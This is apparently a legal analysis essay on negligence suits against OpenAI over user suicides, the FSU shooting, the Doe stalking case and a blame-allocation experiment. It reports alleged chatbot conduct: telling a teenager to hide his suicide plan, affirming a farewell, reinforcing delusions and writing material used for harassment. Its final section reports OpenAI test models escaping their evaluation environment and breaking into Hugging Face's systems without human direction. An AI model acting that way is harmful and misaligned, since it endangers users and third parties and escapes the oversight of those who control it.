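- Mental illness: In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness, and the illness produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person understood the act and could have held back, the defendant is not liable.
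- Intentional wrongdoing: *Tate* also held that a defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress is liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. The family then has no need to prove an uncontrollable impulse.
- Custody or care: Hospitals must take reasonable care to keep patients they know to be suicidal from harming themselves. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court applied this duty to a hospital that had admitted a man after a suicide attempt.

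The exception for mental illness fits some of the coordinated cases. In their request for coordination, the claimants' lawyers attributed all five suicides it covered to harms such as "AI-related delusional disorder". A user who had lost touch with reality may not have been able to choose freely. *Raine* fits less well, because a judge may conclude that a boy who discussed his plans for months understood what he was doing. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), a federal appeals court applied the *Tate* rule to a 14-year-old who killed himself after a school official threatened him with punishment. The negligence claim failed because the evidence did not show an uncontrollable impulse.

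The exception for intentional wrongdoing looks harder for the families to use. They call OpenAI's design choices deliberate, but a company can deliberately build a chatbot that keeps people talking without meaning to distress them. The law also does not treat a model as a person whose intentions a court could attribute to the company.

OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) against applying the custody exception. A young man had taken advice from church counsellors before his suicide, and his parents argued that the counsellors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty. A chatbot that people use as a confidant is more like those counsellors than like a hospital. But *Nally* concerned a failure to rescue. The Raines allege that ChatGPT made Adam's condition worse, and a defendant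 who creates a risk ordinarily owes a duty even without a special relationship.

The families have a broader argument that does not depend on any of the exceptions. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a defendant is liable for the harms whose risk made its conduct careless, even if somebody else's act helped bring them about. If OpenAI was careless because it failed to guard against suicide, then a user's suicide is a harm of that kind and does not break causation.

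California trial judges must follow appellate decisions, so Schulman cannot ignore *Tate*, but he could distinguish it. In *Tate*, a man took his own life after the defendants allegedly threatened and accused him, whereas OpenAI allegedly wrote instructions for how its product should respond to suicidal users. If Schulman reads *Tate* broadly, the families will need psychiatric evidence that each user could not control the suicidal impulse. Foreseeability will matter more if he reads it narrowly.

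### Would the death have happened anyway?

California juries decide factual cause by asking whether the defendant's carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it was not the only one. A jury has to compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had taken a particular precaution.

The standard of proof makes it hard for a family to show that a precaution would have prevented the death. Suppose experts agreed that 80 of every 100 people in a certain condition would die without the precaution, and that only 50 would die if the chatbot ended every conversation about suicide. The precaution would save 30 people, or 37.5 percent of the 80. A jury considering one of those 80 deaths would therefore have to conclude that the precaution would probably not have prevented it. A family relying on such evidence wins only if the precaution would have more than halved the risk.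 Courts in some other states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival, but California courts have refused to.

No expert will have figures this precise, so jurors will work mainly from the transcripts. Much depends on which precaution the family says OpenAI should have taken. If the Raines argue that ChatGPT should have withheld information about methods, OpenAI can reply that Adam would have found it elsewhere. The argument that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations is somewhat stronger, because an ordinary website would not have replaced the relationship the complaint describes. The strongest argument may be that ChatGPT should not have advised him to hide his plan, as it allegedly did. If he would otherwise have let his parents see the signs, they could have intervened, and they can testify about what they would have done.

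OpenAI can argue that, after its 100 referrals to crisis resources, one more would have changed nothing. The family can answer that it is proposing measures other than referrals, and that each referral shows the system had detected the danger and continued the conversation.

Earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat a claim by themselves. A victim's unusual vulnerability does not excuse a negligent defendant, so OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that a less vulnerable teenager would have been unharmed. But the earlier thoughts are evidence that the teenager might have died even without ChatGPT, and OpenAI will use them to argue that.

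The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, has a better answer on this point. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. If the evidence supports that account, OpenAI will have few other causes to point to. It could still argue that many teenagers hide their distress from their families, and that the police were not investigating causation as tort law defines it.

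### Foreseeability

The families' case looks stronger on foreseeability. They need to show only that suicide by a vulnerable user was a foreseeable kind of harm, not that OpenAI could have predicted Adam's death in particular. OpenAI had plainly thought of that harm, because it wrote instructions about suicidal users. The flagged messages are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the company's systems had singled out this account.

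OpenAI's best reply is that ChatGPT has so many users that some will be suicidal whatever the company does. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number at more than 900 million a week. Knowing that some users will die by suicide is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT made any one death more likely. This reply works better against a general accusation that OpenAI should not have released the model than against one about a particular account with hundreds of flagged messages. An automatic flag does not prove that any employee read the message, but a jury could find it careless to build a system that detects danger and does nothing about it.

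### Encouragement and information

Claims that ChatGPT encouraged suicide should fare differently from claims that it provided information. Courts have usually protected people who publish dark material to the general public. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for their 19-year-old son's suicide. A California appeals court rejected the claim on free speech grounds and also held that the suicide was not a foreseeable result of the recordings. It contrasted the recordings with a contest in which a radio station had urged teenage drivers, live on air, to race each other to a disc jockey, whereas Osbourne had not been dealing with particular listeners in real time.

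A chatbot responds to a particular person in real time. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes allegations from one of the coordinated cases that 23-year-old Zane Shamblin indicated to ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life, and that it replied with an affectionate farewell praising him. Few jurors would compare that message to a song if a person had written it.

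The closest case in which a person, rather than a chatbot, encouraged the suicide is probably *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Massachusetts's highest court upheld a young woman's manslaughter conviction because she had pressed her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide after he had stopped. His final act did not break the chain of causation, because her pressure had overcome his will. A civil claimant needs less proof than a prosecutor, so the case helps the families show that words alone can be a cause. But Carter knew her boyfriend was in danger at that moment and intended her words to make him go through with it. The families do not allege that anyone at OpenAI followed these conversations as they happened.

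Four of the original coordinated suits, though not *Raine*, try to rely on a California criminal statute that makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Under negligence per se, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred to the kind of person who suffered it. This would help the families prove breach, but they would still need to prove causation. The word "deliberately" is also a serious obstacle. The court in *McCollum* rejected a similar argument because the defendants had not intended anyone's suicide, and OpenAI will also deny intending any suicide.

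Information without encouragement resembles the mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter*, and is the part of the case most vulnerable to the argument that the user could have found it elsewhere. But information and encouragement may be hard to separate in the transcripts. An answer to a technical question can also encourage the user if it shows no alarm and the user sees the chatbot as a trusted friend.

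### The misuse defence

In its answer, OpenAI also attributes the death to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by TechSpot. The company relies partly on its terms, which prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm. Its causation defence is that the harm came from how Adam used the service, not from how OpenAI built it. Whether the terms bind anyone as a contract is a separate question.

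Misuse ends a claim only if it was unforeseeable. Carmakers, for example, must expect collisions even though no one buys a car to crash it. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, has replied that Adam used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to behave. The alleged May 2024 instruction makes that reply much stronger, since OpenAI cannot easily call a use unforeseeable if it had told its model how to respond to it. The rule against asking about self-harm in OpenAI's terms may even hurt the company, because it shows that OpenAI expected some users to ask.

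The defence could still reduce the damages. California juries divide responsibility by percentage, so if a jury valued a loss at $10 million and assigned 30 percent of the fault to the user, the family would receive $7 million. A jury would judge Adam by what is reasonable for someone of his age and experience, so it is unlikely to assign him a large share of the fault. Some courts refuse to count the suicide against the family if the defendant's duty was to prevent it.

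| How the court treats the user's act | Effect on the negligence claim |
|---|---|
| A free choice that supersedes the developer's carelessness | Ends it |
| An unforeseeable misuse of the service | Ends it |
| A foreseeable act for which the user shares the fault | Reduces the damages |
| The very harm the developer had a duty to prevent | May have no effect |

### Users who survived

Several people in the coordinated proceeding are suing over their own injuries. In the original petition, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin allege delusional disorder and suicidal thoughts, and Allan Brooks alleges delusional disorder. Two claimants who sued in October 2026, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege psychosis brought on by months of manipulation. All five avoid the rule about suicide and can testify about how the conversations affected them. But their negligence claims may be weaker than the bereaved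 families', because the general duty of care protects people from physical harm and they mainly allege mental harm.

The California Supreme Court held in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993) that there is no general duty to avoid carelessly causing emotional distress. Courts worry that such claims are easy to exaggerate, and that one careless act can upset an unlimited number of people. They allow recovery in limited situations:

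- Physical injury: Someone whom the defendant carelessly injures can also recover for the distress that follows from the injury.
- Zone of danger: In many states, a person whom the defendant put in immediate danger of bodily harm can recover for the fright, even if the harm never came.
- Bystanders: Under *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), a close relative can recover in California after being present when the victim was injured and knowing at the time that it was happening.
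- Special relationships: A defendant who takes on responsibility for someone's emotional condition must take care not to damage it. In *Molien v. Kaiser* (1980), a doctor wrongly told a woman she had syphilis and had her tell her husband, and the husband could sue for his distress.

The survivors do not easily fit most of these. A delusion that builds over months is not fright at an approaching danger. A parent who finds out afterwards what a chatbot told a child was not present in the sense *Thing* requires. The rule would probably also defeat a bystander claim by Adam's mother, because she found him hours after his last exchange with ChatGPT. But she does not need a bystander claim, because California's wrongful death statute gives close family a separate claim for the loss of the person's companionship and support, though not for their own grief.

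The survivors' best argument is probably that OpenAI had a special relationship with its users. If OpenAI told its model to give suicidal users a space to feel heard, the survivors can argue that the company took on responsibility for those users' emotional condition. Paul Hebert, who sued in May 2026, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. If he can prove that, he can also show that the company had a warning about him in particular. OpenAI can answer that offering sympathetic conversation to hundreds of millions of people is not like treating a patient, and that *Nally* refused to impose professional duties on amateur counsellors.

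Another route is to show bodily harm. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). If he injured himself, the ordinary duty of care covers the injury and the resulting distress, although OpenAI could again argue that his own act broke the chain of causation. Someone with equally severe delusions who never hurt himself may have no negligence claim. Claimants could also argue that psychosis counts as physical harm because it is an illness like any other. That seems right medically, and a diagnosis or hospital stay would address the worry about exaggeration. But courts have often treated mental illness as emotional harm unless it has physical symptoms.

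If that argument fails, survivors could still sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but only for refunds and court orders, not damages. Oddly, the same careless design would then expose a developer to full damages if the user died but to almost none if the user lived with a lasting mental illness.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded damages for mental harm caused by software, finding Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms. The claimant, a 20-year-old known in court papers as K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and blamed them for her anxiety, depression and distorted view of her body. Jurors set compensation at $3 million, assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube, and added punitive damages that brought the total to $6 million. Bloomberg Government's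 *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that there was also a verdict against a social media company in New Mexico that month.

The verdict is useful evidence of how juries may treat factual cause. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s problems came from a troubled home life, much as OpenAI points to Adam's earlier risk factors. The jury could accept that she had other troubles and still find the platforms a substantial factor. Arguing that the user was already unwell may therefore persuade jurors less than developers hope, particularly once jurors have seen internal documents about what a company knew.

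It also suggests that the limits on emotional distress claims are not a complete barrier in California. K.G.M. alleged mainly mental harm, and her claim reached a jury. The trial was part of the coordinated litigation in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had allowed negligence claims to proceed in *Social Media Cases* (2023). But neither that ruling nor the verdict binds Schulman, and an appeals court could take a narrower view of the duty.

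Chatbot claimants such as the Raines have one advantage over K.G.M. because they can put the chatbot's own words before the jury. Section 230 required her to separate the platforms' design from other users' posts. But K.G.M. used the platforms for more than a decade, while some ChatGPT users allegedly deteriorated within months, which leaves less evidence of how they changed.

Other claimants are already using the social media litigation as a guide. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI. Many of the accusations echo those that Meta had settled in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The verdict does not answer the hardest legal question for the Raines, which is whether a user's suicide relieves a careless company of liability, because K.G.M. survived and her jury never had to decide it.

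## The Florida State University shooting and harm done by someone else

When a chatbot user attacks someone else, the victim's family has some legal advantages over the families of users who died by suicide. The victim never accepted the developer's terms and usually bears none of the blame. But the direct cause of the harm is a crime, and American courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for a crime its customer committed. The best-known suit against an AI developer over a user's crime concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University (FSU).

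### The widow's suit

In April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded five other people at Florida State University's student union. Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the men killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that Ikner, a student at the university, had pleaded not guilty to murder and that Florida's attorney general had announced a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role.

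The *Complaint* filed for Joshi (Bell, Francis, Sellers and colleagues, 2026) relies on chat logs that Florida police obtained, and alleges that Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT over several months. He told it that he was lonely and depressed and that others had bullied him. ChatGPT flattered him, gave him dating advice and suggested a therapist. He also asked about terrorism, earlier school shootings, firearms, and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, he allegedly asked what would follow a shooting at FSU and what would happen to the shooter. ChatGPT answered, and it allegedly never flagged the conversations for a human to review.

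OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to Claims Journal (2026). In September 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360, OpenAI argued that it had no means of knowing the gunman's plans and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped the attack. Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The press had reported no ruling by early December.

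A survivor of the FSU shooting filed a separate federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Families of victims of a school shooting in Canada have also sued OpenAI, according to Claims Journal.

A developer in OpenAI's position can argue that it had no duty to protect people from a third party, that the third party's crime superseded its own carelessness as the legal cause of the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen the crime. Defendants often combine these arguments, but different facts defeat each one.

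### Creating a risk and failing to prevent one

Under section 37 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm, people generally have no duty to protect others from risks they did not create, so a strong swimmer may legally let a stranger drown. Under section 19, however, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, another person's wrongdoing.

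Joshi accuses OpenAI both of contributing to the shooting and of failing to prevent it. She alleges that ChatGPT strengthened Ikner's delusions, endorsed his view of himself as rational, and supplied information he used. If a human adviser had done these things, they would not be described as a failure to rescue. She also alleges that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert a person who could call the police. Taken alone, this second allegation is only that OpenAI failed to stop someone else.

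The California Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the radio contest case that a later court contrasted with Ozzy Osbourne's songs. A teenager racing to reach the disc jockey forced a bystander's car off the road, killing him. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners, but the court said this rule did not apply because the station itself had created the danger.

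Joshi can argue that OpenAI's failure to raise an alarm was part of the same risky conduct. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of a driver who fails to brake. Not braking is an omission, but the driver owes the pedestrian a duty even without a special relationship, because driving created the risk. On this view, OpenAI was conducting the conversation, and raising an alarm was one of the precautions it should have taken.

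That argument works only if the conversations made the attack more likely. OpenAI can reply that a search engine would have supplied the same facts, and that a student would already know when his student union is busy. Joshi's *Complaint* says that one of the two guns ChatGPT had discussed with Ikner failed to fire, so advice about that gun cannot have caused Chabba's death. Her allegations of encouragement therefore matter more than her allegations about information.

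Two cases about phone apps suggest that a developer is more likely to owe a duty of care when its design gives users a reason to act dangerously. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using the video-calling app FaceTime hit a family's car and killed a child. The family argued that Apple should have installed a feature to block calls by drivers. A California appeals court held that Apple owed no duty because the connection between its design and the crash was too weak. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a driver who was allegedly speeding to record her speed with a Snapchat filter hit another car. Georgia's highest court held that the company's duty of care in designing the filter could cover such a crash. Unlike FaceTime, the filter allegedly gave the driver a reason to speed.

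OpenAI can also cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which victims of an Islamic State attack accused social media companies of aiding the group by letting it use their platforms. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim and saw no duty on communication services to cut off customers after discovering that they were using the service illegally. But those companies had passively carried other people's posts, and a model that writes its own replies to a would-be attacker is harder to describe as passive. The claim was also for knowingly aiding terrorism rather than negligence.

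### Could a developer have a duty to warn?

If a court decides that OpenAI did not create the risk, Joshi needs an exception. Section 41 of the Restatement recognises a duty to protect others from a person with whom the defendant has a special relationship. Its examples are parents and their dependent children, custodians and the people in their custody, employers and employees whose jobs help them cause harm, and mental health professionals and their patients. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could add developers and their users.

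The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained him at the psychologist's request, then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning the victim or calling the police.

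Users confide in ChatGPT much as patients confide in therapists, but a therapist has few patients, examines them in person, and can be judged by the profession's standards for assessing danger. No comparable standards exist for chatbots. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway found no authority for treating control over an app as a special relationship with its user.

*Tarasoff* helps Joshi even less because the shooting happened in Florida. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a suit by the parents of a man shot by a psychiatrist's patient, a Florida appeals court refused to adopt the *Tarasoff* rule. It reasoned that psychiatrists do not control outpatients and cannot reliably predict violence. Even in California, the duty to warn has usually depended on an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a youth who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood,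 and he did so within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn because the youth had not threatened an identifiable victim. Joshi does not allege that Ikner named her husband to ChatGPT.

Joshi's *Complaint* also treats OpenAI's founding mission of making AI that benefits all of humanity as a voluntary undertaking to protect the public. The law holds people responsible for protective services they take on, typically if doing the job badly increased the danger or if somebody relied on it. A mission statement seems too vague to count as such an undertaking, and nothing suggests that Chabba, or anyone at FSU, took fewer precautions because of OpenAI's charter.

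She also claims that OpenAI failed to warn the public, but a general notice that some ChatGPT users may be dangerous would have given Chabba no reason to stay away from the student union that day.

### When a crime breaks the chain

Courts once treated a deliberate crime as a superseding cause almost automatically. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a derailed tank car spilled gasoline and a man struck a match, causing an explosion. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad was not liable if the man had meant to start a fire, but could be liable if he had merely been careless.

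Under the newer test, in Section 34 of the Restatement, a defendant can be liable for harm that came from a risk that made its conduct careless. This test could also help the families in the suicide cases. Florida's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Vining v. Avis* (1977). The rental company had allegedly left a car at an airport with the keys in the ignition, and a thief took it and crashed. The court let the claim proceed because the danger of theft is a large part of why leaving the keys in a car is careless.

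Under this approach, the defence fails if OpenAI was careless because ChatGPT might help or encourage a violent user, since an attack by such a user is exactly the harm it should have guarded against. The crime supersedes OpenAI's carelessness only if that carelessness concerned some other danger.

This could be a problem for Joshi, whose *Complaint* puts much of the blame on a design that keeps users talking. If she proved only that this design was careless because it isolates people and disrupts their sleep, OpenAI could escape liability for the shooting, which is a different kind of harm. She would do better to prove that OpenAI knew an agreeable chatbot could reinforce a violent user's fixations.

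### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI's claim that it could not have known what Ikner planned is an argument about foreseeability, and its strength depends on how specifically a court describes the event. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so it was close to certain that somebody planning violence would talk to it, but far from certain that this student would attack this building.

Florida courts consider foreseeability twice, first for duty and then for proximate cause. Under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the judge decides duty by asking whether the defendant's conduct created a general zone of risk. A jury normally decides proximate cause, which depends on the specific facts. OpenAI's ignorance of the plan is therefore a stronger argument against proximate cause than against duty. If the judge follows Conway, who thought that releasing a chatbot to the public had created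 a foreseeable risk, the argument should fail on duty, but OpenAI could still raise it before the jury. Conway sits in a different federal district, so her view does not bind the court hearing Joshi's case.

The accusation that ChatGPT failed to raise an alarm requires more specific foresight. The *Complaint* argues that the conversations, taken together, would have alerted any thinking human. But it was written after the attack and selects a few exchanges from hundreds. A criminology student or a novelist might ask many of the same questions.

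A rough calculation illustrates the burden of precautions. Suppose 900 million people use a chatbot each week and 90 of them are planning an attack. An alarm that catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 81 planners and about 900,000 innocent people. Reviewers would have to read some 11,000 accounts to find each planner, and a duty to report every flagged user would send police to many innocent people.

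Joshi can answer that OpenAI need not report every flag and could reserve human review for accounts that combine several warning signs, such as talk of suicide, an interest in past school shootings and questions about a particular campus. A jury could find OpenAI careless for not building such a system. Joshi would still have to prove that a reviewer would have recognised the danger and that police would have acted in time, which is difficult if the clearest questions came on the day of the attack.

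### Guns, cars and negligent entrustment

A developer with information about a particular user cannot rely on this kind of arithmetic. Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, someone who supplies a thing is liable for the physical harm that results if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use it dangerously. Joshi also claims negligent entrustment, arguing that OpenAI could have suspended Ikner's account.

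The Florida Supreme Court reached opposite results in two leading cases about selling a gun or a car to someone unfit to use it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), it held that a store could be liable for selling a rifle to a man so drunk that the clerk had to help him with the paperwork. He shot his former girlfriend and left her paralysed. In *Horne v. Vic Potamkin Chevrolet* (1988), the court refused to hold a dealer liable for selling a car to a buyer it allegedly knew could not drive safely.

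The gun case helps claimants because it shows that a lawful sale can be negligent when the customer shows signs of danger. It also helps developers, who can distinguish it because the product was a weapon and the clerk had seen the buyer's condition. Selling a gun to someone who appears sober is not negligent entrustment, even though gun shops know that some customers will commit crimes. Most people use chatbots for homework, work or conversation, and a developer that knows only that some users are violent is like a gun shop selling to a customer who appears sober.

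Cars look like a better comparison for AI models because they too are useful to almost everyone and occasionally deadly. A car dealer gives up control of a car by selling it, but a developer that hosts its model keeps control and supplies the model again with every answer. That makes the developer more like a rental company that learns of a customer's drunk driving and rents to him again the next day. A developer that releases open weights is more like the dealer, since it also gives up control and usually knows nothing about the people who download them.

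Most of these claims will probably depend on how much the supplier must know. Joshi alleges that OpenAI "knew or should have known" that Ikner was dangerous. The traditional rule is stricter. It requires that the supplier had "reason to know" of the danger, meaning that it already held information from which a reasonable person would have inferred the danger. The rule does not require the supplier to investigate. OpenAI stored Ikner's messages, but it is an open question whether a company holds information in this sense when no employee has read it.

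OpenAI could also object that the traditional rule covers only physical things. This would revive the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product or a service, but a claimant could avoid that dispute by pleading ordinary negligence in keeping the account open.

### What encouragement and specific knowledge add

The suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, contain stronger allegations of encouragement. His mother's estate alleges in California state court that ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid beliefs and cast the people around him, including her, as enemies. If that is right, ChatGPT helped give Soelberg his motive, so OpenAI did more than fail to prevent a crime. It would also be hard to treat the killing as an independent act that supersedes OpenAI's negligence. OpenAI's best defense would be to dispute factual causation, because severe delusions can develop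 without a chatbot and might have led to the same killing.

In April 2026, Judge Seeborg ruled that the federal suit by Soelberg's own estate, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, need not wait for the mother's case. He had "substantial doubt" that her case would resolve the federal claims, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. He did not decide whether the claims have merit. The two estates rely on the same conversations, but her estate has to overcome the rules about third parties and his the rule about suicide.

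*Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in April 2026, adds an allegation of specific knowledge. In the *Complaint*, Moghaddas (2026) alleges that the former boyfriend of a woman suing as Jane Doe came to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. ChatGPT allegedly agreed, rated him a "level 10 in sanity", and wrote dozens of reports in clinical language that presented Doe as manipulative. One report scored his integrity at 96 percent and hers at 26 percent. He allegedly used the reports to harass her and sent some to people she knew.

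In August 2025, OpenAI's automated system allegedly flagged his account for activity involving mass-casualty weapons and shut it down. A safety team member then reviewed the account, decided the shutdown was a mistake, and restored it. In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. The company allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised appropriate action, and did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced charges including assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

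These facts would help Doe on almost every point where Joshi is weak. A named victim warned OpenAI about a named user, so Doe's case resembles *Tarasoff* more closely than Joshi does. OpenAI's promise to act is a much more specific undertaking than its mission statement, and it would help Doe even more if she delayed other steps because she trusted it. Her claim of negligent entrustment has a close precedent in *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016). A mother had begged a gun shop not to sell to her mentally ill daughter, but the shop sold the daughter a gun anyway, and she killed her father. Missouri's highest court let the claim proceed.

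Doe's case also has weaknesses. She has no direct access to the chat logs, and her *Complaint* relies largely on what her former boyfriend sent her. A flag about weapons does not necessarily show that he was a stalker. He could have gone on threatening her without ChatGPT, or used another chatbot. Her main injury is fear, and California limits negligence claims for distress alone. *Potter* allows some of these claims where the defendant's breach of another duty threatened the claimant with physical injury, and Doe's may qualify because of the death threats.

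| Suit | ChatGPT's alleged part | OpenAI's alleged knowledge | Hardest point for the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi (FSU shooting) | Information and some encouragement | Stored chats, with no flag | Duty, and whether an alarm would have prevented the attack |
| Soelberg's mother | Reinforced the killer's delusions | Depends mainly on the chats | Whether he would have killed her anyway |
| Doe | Reinforced delusions and wrote material he used against her | Flag, human review and the victim's own report | Whether closing the account would have stopped him, and the limits on distress claims |

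### Dividing the fault

If a court finds that both the developer and the attacker caused the harm, the jury divides the fault between them by percentage, as it could in *Raine*. A victim like Chabba should bear none of it. Who pays the attacker's share is harder to settle, because he is usually in prison and has little money.

States use two basic rules. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, and that defendant can try to recover the excess from the others. Suppose a jury values a death at $10 million, of which $4 million is lost income and other economic loss, and assigns 90 percent of the fault to the gunman and 10 percent to the developer.

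| Rule | What the developer pays |
|---|---|
| Several liability | $1 million |
| Joint and several liability | $10 million |
| California's mixed rule: joint for economic loss, several for the rest | $4.6 million |

Florida abolished joint and several liability for most negligence claims in 2006, which suggests that OpenAI would owe only its own share of the damages. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a suit over a shooting in a store's parking lot, the Florida Supreme Court held that a careless defendant could not reduce its share by blaming the criminal it should have guarded against. In 2023 the legislature required juries to count the criminal's share in suits against property owners, but it did not mention software companies. If the older rule still applies to them, OpenAI could owe Joshi all of the damages even if the jury thought Ikner was far more to blame.

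Doe would fare worse on this point. Damages for fear and distress are not economic loss, so under California's rule OpenAI would pay only the share that matches its percentage of fault.

### Jurors who blame the AI

An AI model is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued or pay damages. Jurors may still blame it, and then someone else has to bear its share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on where that blame goes, with 199 people in the United States.

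Each participant judged two of four written scenarios: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and deleted business data. In the first phase, they divided fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user, and the AI itself. In the second, they learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided it again. In the third, they learned how legal rules would turn their percentages into money, saw the results on a live calculator, and could change their answers.

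Nguyen and colleagues found that 69 of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both scenarios, or 36 percent, blamed the AI in at least one. When they could no longer blame the AI, they often moved some of its share to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. Of those two shares, only the victim's grew in 23 answers, only the user's in 31, and both in 17. One participant first gave the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. With the AI removed, the victim's share rose to 25 percent and the user's to 45, while the company's fell to 30.

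The 73 percent figure assumes that the company should take on all of the AI's share of fault, as an employer does for an employee. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19 percent to the employer's 45. But removing any party from the calculation raises everyone else's percentage unless one of them takes on the whole share. When a defendant cannot pay, courts often divide that defendant's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their original shares. If the AI's share is divided this way, extra blame moved to the victim or user in only 27 percent of answers. That lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame away from the company.

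Learning the financial consequences changed few verdicts. When participants had learned a rule with a threshold that changes who pays, 10 of their 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 when they had not. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would distort their findings. They concede that this rule would not help when jurors shift blame only to the victim.

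The experiment is a limited guide to real trials. Participants were online workers with university degrees who read short descriptions alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. None of the scenarios involved a violent attack, and participants judged deployers without considering the developer separately. A real verdict form would not list the AI, so jurors might never assign it a share of the blame that they would then have to shift to others.

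In a case like Joshi's, jurors who blame ChatGPT seem much more likely to shift that blame to the gunman than to the man he killed. With the $10 million loss in the example, each percentage point of fault shifted from OpenAI to the gunman would cost the family $100,000 under several liability and nothing under joint and several liability.

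## The Hugging Face intrusion and the bar on purely financial losses

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No outside user had misused the models, whereas in the Florida State University case a gunman's crime came between the model and the victims. OpenAI had also neither sold nor released the model mainly responsible for the intrusion. A negligence suit by Hugging Face would therefore avoid most of the defences OpenAI has raised elsewhere. Its weak point would be the kind of loss, because negligence law rarely compensates a claimant who has lost only money.

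### What the intrusion affected

The models left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. They were operating under reduced safeguards, and an internal-only research model drove most of the activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

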